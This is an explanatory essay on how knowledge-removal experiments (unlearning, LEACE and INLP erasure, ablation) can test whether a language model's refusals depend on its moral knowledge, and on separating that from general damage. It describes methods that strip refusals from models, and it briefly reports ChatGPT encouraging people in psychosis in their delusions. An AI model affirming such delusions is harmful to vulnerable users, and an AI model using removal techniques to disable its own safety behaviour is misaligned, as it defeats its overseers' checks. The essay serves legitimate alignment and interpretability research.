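# When aligned behavior collapses after knowledge removal: telling lost motivation from general damage

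## What a removal experiment tests, and how damage can mislead it

A knowledge-removal experiment removes specific knowledge from a trained language model and compares the model's behavior before and after. The techniques were developed mainly for privacy and data deletion, but AI safety researchers also use them to find out what a model's good behavior depends on. Suppose a chat model refuses harmful requests. When a user asks how to poison a neighbor's dog, it declines and explains why. Researchers then train the model further until it loses its moral knowledge and can no longer pick the cruel act out of a pair of stories or explain what is wrong with fraud. When they ask about the dog again, the model does not refuse.

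We need to distinguish value knowledge from aligned behavior to judge whether the model had been refusing because of what it knew about right and wrong. Value knowledge is what a model can state or recognize about right, wrong, harm and what people want. Aligned behavior is conduct that fits the intended values, such as refusing a harmful request or answering honestly.

People in AI safety have long disagreed about how closely understanding human values is tied to being motivated by them. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can state that people in psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, but has encouraged such people in their delusions. On this view, a system can understand a moral precept without having a motive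 to act on it. The online essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* records the opposing complaint that language models picked up common sense and human intentions fairly easily, so the pessimists should revise their views. The pessimists reply that they always expected a capable system to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that a system could know what honesty means and be unmoved by it. But training on human text gives models human-like concepts very early, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to structure their motivation.

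Refusals alone don't show whether a model acts from an understanding of harm, because a model trained to give a stock refusal to words like "poison" would also refuse the question about the dog. Finding moral knowledge inside the model doesn't help much either. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to read a property off a model's internal activations, but Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses that property. A removal experiment tests whether the refusals depend on the moral knowledge. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) trace the reasoning to neuroscience, where researchers damage or silence part of a brain to learn whether some function depends on it. Removing the moral knowledge should stop the refusals if they depend on it, and leave them in place if they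 are a trained reflex.

### Unlearning, erasure and ablation

Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's performance on a forget set, the examples of what it should lose, while trying to hold its performance on a retain set, the examples of what it should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum. In simplified notation, training looks for parameters θ that make the following quantity small:

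J(θ) = a·F(θ) + b·R(θ) + c·P(θ, θ₀)

F is the forget term. R is the model's average loss on the retain set, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. P is an optional penalty for moving away from the original parameters θ₀, and a, b and c weight the three terms. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, F is the negative of the loss on the forget set, so minimizing J raises that loss. Other methods push the activations on forget examples toward random noise. R protects only what researchers put into the retain set, or what resembles it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes another family of methods, which train a model to answer sensitive questions with a fixed refusal. These methods are a poor fit for the experiment on refusals because they would change the behavior it measures.

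Erasure transforms a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used linear method, least-squares concept erasure. If the property is whether a request is harmful, LEACE shifts the activations until their average is the same for harmful and harmless requests. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change possible for an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), and for a two-valued property it removes at most one direction of the suitably rescaled activations. The change is therefore small, but the guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear.

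Ablation switches off chosen parameters, components or directions in a model. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process it at each position. The network still needs a value in place of the missing part, so the researcher has to supply one, and the choice matters a good deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the common choices: zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input drawn at random.

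### Three explanations of the collapse

The experiment is meant to test whether the model refused because of what it understood about harm, and so lost its disposition to refuse when it lost that understanding. I call this lost motivation. Barez and colleagues offer some general support for it by describing value alignment as a property that emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities. But their mention of capabilities also allows a much less interesting explanation, that the removal damaged the model more generally.

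Another possibility is lost recognition, in which the model is still motivated to avoid harm but can no longer tell what is harmful. Barez and colleagues warn that a model stripped of detailed knowledge about security vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid similar vulnerabilities in a new setting. Research on model internals gives reason to take this possibility seriously. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents causal evidence that the two are encoded separately, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) links refusal to a narrow harm signal rather than to the broad moral knowledge a model uses to judge right and wrong.

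A model that stops refusing because it no longer recognizes which requests to refuse could have had almost any motive for refusing. A model that refuses only because training rewarded refusals still has to tell which requests call for one. Similarly, a person who obeys the law purely from fear of prison will start to break it if he loses his knowledge of it, though he never cared about the law in the first place. Even a perfect removal experiment tests only whether the behavior depends on the knowledge, not whether the model acts from its values.

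The less interesting explanation is that the removal damaged the model's general competence, meaning its fluency, reasoning, comprehension and instruction following outside the removed subject. Refusing requires all of these abilities. The model has to parse the request, connect it with the policy it learned in training, withhold the kind of helpful answer it should give to most requests, and write something intelligible. If it fails at any of these steps, it won't refuse. According to Barez and colleagues, gradient ascent over all of a model's parameters tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge and abilities along with the target.

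Scoring can make the confusion worse. If researchers count a reply as a refusal only when it contains a phrase like "I can't help with that", they will score broken English as compliance. It therefore helps to read what the model writes instead of a refusal. Gibberish points to damage. An accurate, fluent answer about poison rules out the most severe damage, but the model may still have lost much of its ability to follow a policy.

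### Two paths from removal to behavior

The removal can change behavior in two ways. It can act through the loss of value knowledge, which covers both lost motivation and lost recognition, or through damage to general competence. The researcher performs the removal and observes the behavior, so the raw drop in refusals combines any effects of the two. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this difficulty for interventions on activations generally, where a change in behavior may come from the property that researchers targeted or from collateral damage, meaning the unintended loss of general competence or other knowledge.

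A little notation shows what is missing. Let B(K, C) be the refusal rate of a model with value knowledge K and general competence C, where 1 means intact and 0 means at the level that the removal leaves behind. The raw drop then splits into two parts:

B(1,1) − B(0,0) = [B(1,1) − B(1,0)] + [B(1,0) − B(0,0)]

The first bracket is the cost of the damage alone. The second is the further cost of losing the value knowledge in a model with that damage. Suppose that refusals fall from 95% to 40%, a raw drop of 55 points. If an equally damaged model with its moral knowledge intact would refuse 90% of the time, damage accounts for 5 points and lost knowledge for 50. If it would refuse 45% of the time, the shares are reversed. Nothing in a before-and-after comparison distinguishes these cases, because the comparison never observes B(1,0). Capability matching, which compares models that have lost equal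 general competence when only one has lost the target knowledge, is an attempt to observe it. (The split also depends on where one starts. Moral knowledge might make more difference in an undamaged model than in a damaged one, and then no single number is "the" effect of the knowledge.)

Results from Canby and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a more careful removal would close the competence route. They call an intervention complete if it fully transforms the targeted property and selective if it leaves other properties alone, and they measured both with separately trained probes. They tested subject-verb agreement in BERT, an early language model, comparing two methods that remove a grammatical property with four that switch it to its opposite value. Each method traded completeness against selectivity, none was reliable at every layer, and the removal methods did far worse than the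 switching methods. Grammatical number is very different from moral knowledge, so the scores themselves do not carry over, but the trade-off is still a reason for caution. A researcher who strengthens a removal to make sure the moral knowledge is gone may also be altering other properties that the model's competence depends on.

Ablation can harm a model in ways that go beyond removing information. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes information that later steps needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training and becomes incoherent. To estimate how much of the harm comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least. Because that constant also carries no information about the input,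 any extra damage from a cruder replacement must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average value, so most of the component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

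*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the network produces naturally. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others trigger computations the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that in a real network there is no ground truth for checking which has happened.

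### Entanglement

Better tools would reduce spoofing but would do less about entanglement, in which the knowledge researchers want to remove shares activations, processing pathways or parameters with what they want to keep. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained models that differed in how entangled biology was with other subjects. They found that unlearning biology generally did less damage elsewhere in the less entangled models. So damage depends partly on the model, and a competent researcher using a good method can still cause it.

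How much tasks share parts of a model depends on the scale of the parts examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits, the small sets of components that seem responsible for a given task, for six tasks in five models. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, but ablating another task's circuit hurt almost as much. The difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Doing more damage than a random ablation therefore doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task, because the same components also mattered for most of the other tasks.

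Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neurons harmed that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, so the tasks are not completely entangled. But the neuron circuits varied more from example to example. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for the larger components. Removing only the recurring neurons may therefore leave in place much of what the model uses.

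Li and Subramani did not study moral knowledge, but there is reason to expect it to be harder to remove cleanly than addition. A model needs to know about bodies, intentions, consent and consequences to recognize harm, and it needs the same knowledge to follow a news story. Barez and colleagues suspect that removing a model's ability to generate harmful content could impair its grasp of context and nuance in related but benign subjects. Value knowledge and instruction following may even share some concepts. A model cannot obey the instruction "you must not reveal the password" without some grasp of what a prohibition is, and that grasp is also part of value knowledge. To the extent that the two share concepts, even a more precise technique could not separate them, so general damage remains a possible explanation however carefully the researchers work.

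### If the refusals survive

Suppose instead that the model still refuses to help poison the dog, and a manipulation check, which tests whether the removal worked as intended, confirms that the moral knowledge is gone. Then these refusals did not depend on that knowledge. They may come from a reflex, or from some narrow signal that the removal left intact. This would count against the idea that the model had been acting from its moral understanding, at least for the requests in the test. Damage is a less plausible explanation here, since a loss of competence should ordinarily make a correct refusal harder to produce.

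If refusals survive the removal, the main worry is that the knowledge was still there. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, which blocks an output and may leave the underlying influence recoverable. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) links the survival of knowledge after unlearning to how entangled it was beforehand. Another possible explanation is self-repair, which He and colleagues list among the reasons why interventions on a network can disappoint. Other parts of the network compensate for the part that researchers disturbed, so the refusals might have depended on the removed component until it was removed.

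Damage can also occasionally look like good behavior. A model that refuses everything will refuse the question about the dog, and a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry cannot give a dangerous answer. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for scientific subjects, distinguishes harmless replies due to alignment from those due to ignorance. Most were due to alignment, but an experiment that removes knowledge could easily change that proportion. Researchers can catch much of this by testing the model on ordinary requests as well. If it declines to help poison the dog but gives sound advice on feeding it, it is not simply refusing everything.

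These doubts concern whether the knowledge has really gone and whether the refusals are real, and researchers can test both fairly directly. A collapse in refusals is harder to interpret because lost motivation, lost recognition, general damage and spoofing all predict it, even when the knowledge has verifiably gone. Showing that some other ability survived does not rule out general damage, because refusing may be more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore put more trust in what He and colleagues describe as a double dissociation. Here, that would mean one removal that abolishes refusals but spares another ability, such as following formatting instructions, and a different removal that does the opposite. This would be strong evidence against general damage, but it would still not separate lost motivation from lost recognition, since a model that no longer cares about harm and one that no longer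 recognizes it would both stop refusing and still format correctly.

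## Removing linguistic knowledge: random-removal and restoration controls

Research on grammar provides two controls for general damage. Grammar suits these controls better than morality does because linguists largely agree on which words are nouns, and a language model's grasp of grammar shows directly in how well it predicts words.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict a word. BERT represents each word of a sentence as a vector of 768 activations, and its final layer turns that vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Probes could already recover a word's part of speech from this vector. To find out whether BERT uses that information, Elazar and colleagues removed it from the vector and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly.

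### Projecting a property out of BERT

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), defeats one classifier after another. For part of speech it runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from an activation vector h. The classifier is a matrix W with one row for each part of speech, and it scores the word by computing Wh.
2. Treat each row of W as a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and delete whatever part of h lies along those directions. In symbols, multiply h by a projection matrix P for which WPh = 0. The classifier now gives every word the same scores, so it cannot tell a noun from a verb.
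3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It often finds the part of speech again along other directions, so delete those too. Stop when a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's final layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing information about 12 coarse parts of speech required deleting 264 of the 768 directions. Removing information about 41 syntactic relations, such as subject and object, required deleting 738, which would damage almost any ability.

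### Random directions and returned labels

Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. The random-removal control deletes the same number of random directions. If this hurts word prediction as much as the targeted removal does, they conclude there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. For the restoration control, they attached a code for the correct label to each projected vector, retrained the final layer to use it, and checked whether accuracy recovered. If the removal took away only the part of speech, supplying it again should restore accuracy.

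The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly in the tests by Elazar and colleagues. The intact model scores high because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions deleted | Intact | Random removal | Targeted removal | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
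| Syntactic relation | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

The first control gives a clear result for coarse parts of speech. Deleting 264 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about 4 points, while deleting the 264 directions that carried the part of speech lowered it by 32. Removing syntactic relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, the most of any property in the table, but the random removal alone lowered it by 82. Elazar and colleagues still count syntactic relations among the properties that BERT relies on, though only the 5-point difference supports that conclusion.

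The last row is an example of information that a probe can read but the final layer doesn't need. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet deleting this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no relation between how easily a probe could read a property and how much harm removing it did.

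They also ran the experiment with the target word hidden, as most target words were during BERT's training. Accuracy before any removal was 57%. Removing syntactic relations took 820 directions, more than the representation space has, and accuracy fell to 4.67%. Removing 820 random directions also gave 4.67%, because both removals had erased the whole representation.

The errors provide another check on general damage. With the word hidden and the coarse part of speech removed, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (words like "the" and "a"), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. In the sentences that the researchers read by hand, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Losing part of speech should produce this pattern, because English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing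 word is one nearly gives the answer, whereas knowing that it is a noun helps very little.

The restoration test is hard to interpret because it did more than undo the removal. Returning the coarse part of speech brought accuracy to 97.3%, which is higher than the intact model's. With the word hidden, accuracy rose to 66%, against 57% for the intact model. The intact model had to infer a hidden word's part of speech from context, while the restored model was given it. When Elazar and colleagues gave the labels to an undamaged BERT and retrained it in the same way, it also gained 3 to 4 points, so a restored model should be compared with an undamaged one that has had the same help. Restoring value knowledge by writing a moral rule into the prompt will raise the same difficulty. Elazar and colleagues also point out that even a full recovery shows only that the label can make up for the damage,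 not that the removal left everything else intact.

### Erasers that delete less

Most of these difficulties come from deleting hundreds of directions, and later methods need to delete far fewer. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 labels. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 independent dimensions from the activations, but part of speech could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common label. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where in the network part of speech matters. INLP did the most harm when applied at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11.

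Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the original experiment for three of its properties. With INLP, two of the three failed the random-removal control. Removing syntactic relations left BERT at 8.7% accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions left it at 4.7%. For fine parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%. The original conclusion about fine parts of speech had seemed secure because targeted removal lowered accuracy 44 points more than random removal, but the rerun did not reproduce that result. The number of rounds INLP needs depends partly on chance, and it needed more in the rerun than in 2020.

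They then tried two alternatives, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection deletes one direction for each label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the rest. Both methods passed the control for all three properties. After syntactic relations were removed, BERT still predicted 79.5% of words correctly with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, against about 94% after random removal. The loss was therefore between about 7 and 15 points, compared with 85 under INLP. BERT does seem to use syntactic relations, but most of the original collapse was unrelated to them.

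In the restoration control, returning the labels after mean projection or LEACE brought accuracy to about 97% for every property. It also brought accuracy to 87% after INLP had removed syntactic relations, even though random removal did more harm than targeted removal in that case. So the restoration control largely supported the claim that BERT used syntactic relations, while the random-removal control gave no evidence for it. This is probably because retraining the final layer repairs many kinds of damage, including damage unrelated to syntax. Giving a randomly damaged model the same labels and retraining would show how much of the recovery comes from restoring the property.

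All these removals act on one layer at a time, so the rest of the network can recover what is missing. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. The paper tests this on larger models from the LLaMA and Pythia families and measures loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's loss was 0.69 both before the intervention and after random erasure, 1.73 after LEACE, and 3.24 after SAL, an older method that doesn't account for correlations between features.

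Both methods pass the random-removal control easily, yet SAL's estimate of how much the model depends on part of speech is two and a half times LEACE's. The paper attributes the excess to collateral damage and concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. Passing the control easily therefore doesn't show how much of a drop comes from losing the target knowledge. Even the LEACE figures may be too high. Pythia 12B's score rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 expected from a model that ignores context and knows only how common each token is. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than that.

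*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer variant, SPLINCE, which erases a property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label of a chosen task. It could protect part of the model's general competence during a removal. In an experiment on refusals, though, the researcher would have to exclude refusal from the protected tasks, or the method would preserve the behavior whose loss the experiment is supposed to detect.

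### Why equal size need not mean equal damage

The random-removal control assumes that deleting k random directions is as disruptive as deleting k chosen ones, apart from the information about the property. A little geometry shows what is wrong with this. Deleting a direction u from an activation vector h reduces the squared length of h by (u·h)². Over 768 perpendicular directions these reductions add up to the whole squared length, so k random directions remove a share of about k/768 on average. If a projection removes a share s, the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one is

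cos(h, Ph) = √(1 − s)

A cosine of 1 means that the vector's direction is unchanged. For the removal of 41 random directions, the formula gives 0.97, which matches what Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured. When mean projection deleted 41 directions to remove syntactic relations, the cosine fell to 0.83, which implies that the deletion took about 31% of the vector's squared length, against 5% for the random directions. BERT's activations are large along the directions that separate grammatical classes, so the random control disturbed the activations only about a sixth as much, even though it removed the same number of directions.

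With INLP, the random control instead removed more than the targeted removal did. INLP deleted 779 directions to remove syntactic relations, but many of them overlapped, so the activations lost only 629 of their 739 independent dimensions. Deleting 779 random directions removes all 739, which is why the random control did more harm. It left accuracy at 4.67%, the same figure that Elazar and colleagues got when they deleted everything. That figure is probably just the frequency of the one word that BERT then gave every time. So the failed control does not show that BERT ignores syntactic relations, and the results with gentler methods suggest that it uses them.

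A random removal of equal size can therefore do too much or too little general damage. Too much damage hides a real dependence, while too little makes nearly any targeted removal look specific, which is the greater danger for experiments on aligned behavior. In the earlier example, refusals fell from 95% to 40%. Suppose an equally large random removal leaves them at 94%. If it also leaves the model's fluency and reasoning untouched, the comparison only shows how an undamaged model behaves, so it is not strong evidence that refusals depend on moral knowledge. The right comparison is with B(1,0), the refusal rate of a model that has its moral knowledge but has suffered the same general damage as the targeted removal caused.

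Matching how far the activations move would help, but some movements affect a model's output much more than others of the same length. Matching the two models by performance is a more direct remedy.

### Unlearning one step of an argument

Unlearning changes a model's parameters, so a random-removal control has no obvious number of directions to match. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used other checks in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, reflects what the answer depends on. One of their questions was whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one model's reasoning included the remark that skill at rapping doesn't make a person good at mathematics. The researchers trained the model to make that one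 sentence less likely, then asked the question again to see whether the answer changed.

The experiments used four small chat models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and unlearned each reasoning step separately. The training targeted only content words, such as nouns and verbs, because in early trials the models often lost the ability to put reasoning into words. The model then had to answer without writing any reasoning, so that its answer would depend on its parameters and not on text it had just produced.

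The study has three checks. Efficacy, the manipulation check, is the percentage by which unlearning lowers the model's probability for the sentence. Specificity is the share of answers that stay the same on 20 other questions from the same set. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across combinations of model and question set, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% and average specificity from 95% to 99.5%. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The researchers did not aim for 100% efficacy because making an ordinary sentence impossible would probably harm the model's fluency.

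For 22% to 71% of the questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer. These figures are higher than the rate per step, which was 8% to 32%, because a chain has about eight steps and each gives the answer another chance to change.

Specificity provides a baseline. For the smaller of the two Llama models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question 27% of the time and the answer to another question 3% of the time. This is a better comparison than random removal because both figures come from the same damaged models, so the damage is equal by construction. However, the specificity scores average over all five rounds of unlearning, so they may understate the damage at the end. The other questions are also mostly about other subjects. If unlearning the sentence about Eminem had weakened everything the model knew about musicians,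 20 questions drawn at random would probably not reveal it.

Stronger unlearning brings the general damage back. In trials on 30 StrategyQA questions with the larger Llama model, Tutek and colleagues raised the learning rate step by step:

| Efficacy | Specificity | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 95% | 33% |
| 70% | 79% | 87% |
| 81% | 60% | 97% |

Across models and question sets, they found a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and changed answers, which they take to suggest that the models' written reasoning is generally faithful. But answers to unrelated questions also changed, and general damage from unlearning would produce the same correlation. The main results are less open to this objection because the researchers chose the most effective setting that kept specificity at about 95%, without regard to how many answers changed.

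When a model changed its answer, they also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare its old and new reasoning. GPT-4o mini judged that the two supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and question set. So the models could usually still argue for an answer, which counts against the most severe kinds of damage.

These checks would need additions before anyone used them on refusals. Lowering the probability of one sentence does not show that the model has lost the knowledge, because it might still express it in other words. MMLU answers are single letters, so a model could keep its score while losing much of its ability to follow a policy over a longer reply.

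### Lesions in multilingual models

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between the effects of targeted and random removal can be. The researchers studied how well language models predict human brain activity, which they call "brain-model alignment" and which is unrelated to values. They chose models without chat training to keep the effects of that training out of the results.

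The brain data came from 112 people who were scanned while they listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Cui and colleagues fed the same text to six multilingual models and took the activations from the final layer. For every small region of each listener's cortex, they fitted a linear model that predicts the recorded signal from the activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual signals in a part of the recording not used for fitting.

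To find the weights that matter for language, they trained each model further on novels in one language at a time and gave every weight θ an importance score:

I(θ) = |θ| · Σ |∂L/∂θ|

L is the prediction loss, and the sum runs over the training steps. They added up each weight's scores for the three languages, called the 1% of weights with the highest totals the shared core, and set those weights to zero. The brain-prediction score fell by 60% on average.

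The lesion also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. Cui and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's, would have a perplexity of 150,000. The lesioned model's perplexity was about 25 times higher because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens. This suggests that zeroing the weights sent false signals to the later layers, much as Li and Janson found when they set components to zero.

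A collapse on this scale could explain the loss of brain prediction even if the core had no special role. Cui and colleagues respond that they compared the core lesion with a random ablation, and that the losses in prediction were concentrated in the brain's language areas instead of spreading evenly.

Neither reply is strong. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −θ·∂L/∂θ, so the importance score approximately estimates how much harm each deletion will do. The core is more or less the 1% of weights whose removal should damage language modeling most, and a random 1% will contain few of them. The core lesion is therefore designed to do much more damage than a random lesion of the same size. The losses were largest in the language areas, but the intact models had also predicted activity best there. Any lesion that ruined the activations would produce the same pattern, because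 there was little to lose elsewhere.

Cui and colleagues list capability degradation as a confound for the core lesion. They write that their controls make a purely nonspecific explanation less plausible but "do not fully resolve it". They recommend varying the percentage of weights removed and adding controls that remove different weights while holding the loss of language modeling constant.

Their language-specific lesions are more informative. For each language, they ranked the weights by how much more important they were for that language than for either of the others, and again set the top 1% to zero. These lesions were much milder and left overall function in place. Activations for the three languages stayed in separate clusters, whereas the core lesion had pushed them together. In Mistral-8B, the model the paper presents in detail, each lesion reduced brain prediction most for native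 speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also affected prediction for each other's speakers more than for Chinese speakers, as expected for related languages.

Here each lesion serves as a control for the other two. All three remove the same number of weights, target weights that matter for some language, and don't leave the model unusable. A general loss of ability would not produce the matching pattern. This design still leaves a narrower confound, since a lesion aimed at English should make the model worse at English, which could by itself make it worse at predicting English speakers' brain activity.

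## Unlearning biology: how far the damage spreads

Like a lesion, unlearning can damage more than its target, and entanglement should make the damage worse. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues tested this by making models unlearn biology. They varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed, whereas earlier experiments on entanglement had used one model and varied the data or the method.

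### Training models to keep biology apart

The researchers trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They split the articles into three groups by topic. Biology, about 3.7% of the text, was the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group. Everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from the other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that controls which parameters learn from which articles. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units as a biology subnetwork. Training then treated articles in three ways:

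- On biology articles, only the biology subnetwork learned. Every other parameter kept its value.
- On a random 10% of the other articles, the biology subnetwork was off, so the remaining parameters had to learn to predict the text without it.
- On the other 90%, all parameters learned as usual.

The six models differed in how much of their training used masking: none, the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or all of it. The method's inventors delete the subnetwork after training to remove the knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place to see how ordinary unlearning would work on each model.

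They also had to check that masking had reduced entanglement. They ran passages from each group through the models, averaged the final-layer activations over each passage, and scaled the result to length one. Each passage then becomes a point, and each subject a cloud of points. One of their three measures compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them:

E = (V_B + V_R) / (‖μ_B − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²)

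V_B is the average squared distance of the biology points from their mean, μ_B. V_R and μ_R are the same quantities for the retain set, and μ is the overall mean. Clouds that overlap heavily have a high score. The other two measures are distances between the clouds. All three measures showed biology moving away from the retain set as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The adjacent and retain groups, which masking treated alike, also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

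### The cost of equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to unlearn biology from every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology articles while training on the retain set. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for biology toward random directions and holds the activations for the retain set in place. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while driving the parameters away from their starting values, and uses no biology text.

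A fair comparison needs equal forgetting, since a model that forgets less usually also has less general damage. The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), which multiplies perplexity on biology by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The rise in retain-set loss was about 4 times smaller for the most separated models than for the most entangled model under gradient ascent and RMU, but only 1.3 times smaller under weight divergence, where the error ranges overlapped. Separation may help less under weight divergence because that method has no biology text to target.

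In the one exception to this pattern, the model with 20% masking did about as well under RMU as the separated models, although it ranked among the entangled models on all three measures. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

The adjacent subjects were at greater risk because they are closest to biology and no method trained the model on them to preserve that knowledge. Gradient ascent again did about 4 times more damage to them in the most entangled model than in the separated ones. For RMU, the researchers found no clear order.

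They point out that they could not change entanglement alone, since masking changes the whole course of training and may alter other properties. For example, masking also concentrates biology in a small group of parameters, which might make it easier to remove even if its activations still overlapped with those of other subjects. The models also started from different losses, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that each lost the same share of its biology knowledge.

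*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides some support from an experiment that changed an existing model. The model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, had learned facts about fictional authors from TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. For five passes through the data, Tang and Khanna pushed the activations for the facts to be forgotten away from those for the facts to be kept, without training the model to forget anything. They then ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten more passes. The combined score for forgetting and usefulness reached 0.771, compared with 0.734 for fifteen passes of the ordinary method alone. With a second method, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. This experiment also changed more than entanglement, because the first stage alone halved a measure of how easily the model could reproduce the memorized answers.

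Both experiments suggest that separating knowledge reduces the collateral damage from removing it. Chat models are not normally trained to keep their moral knowledge separate, so they probably resemble the most entangled models.

### When more forgetting is only damage

Wybitul and colleagues also had to decide when to stop unlearning. A model that has never read a biology article can still predict much of one, because it knows English and has read about medicine and farming. Its loss on biology text is therefore high but limited. The researchers trained such a model by filtering the biology articles out of its data, and stopped unlearning once

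ℓ_bio(unlearned) > ℓ_bio(never trained on biology) + a small buffer

ℓ_bio is the loss on biology text. The paper attributes any rise in ℓ_bio beyond this point to degradation of the model, not to the removal of biology knowledge.

The same rule applies to moral knowledge. A model with no moral knowledge would still pick the cruel act out of a pair about half the time by guessing. Once unlearning has reduced a model's accuracy to 50%, more unlearning cannot remove any further knowledge that this test measures. If the researcher continues and refusals keep falling, either the model had moral knowledge that the test missed, or the training is now damaging something else.

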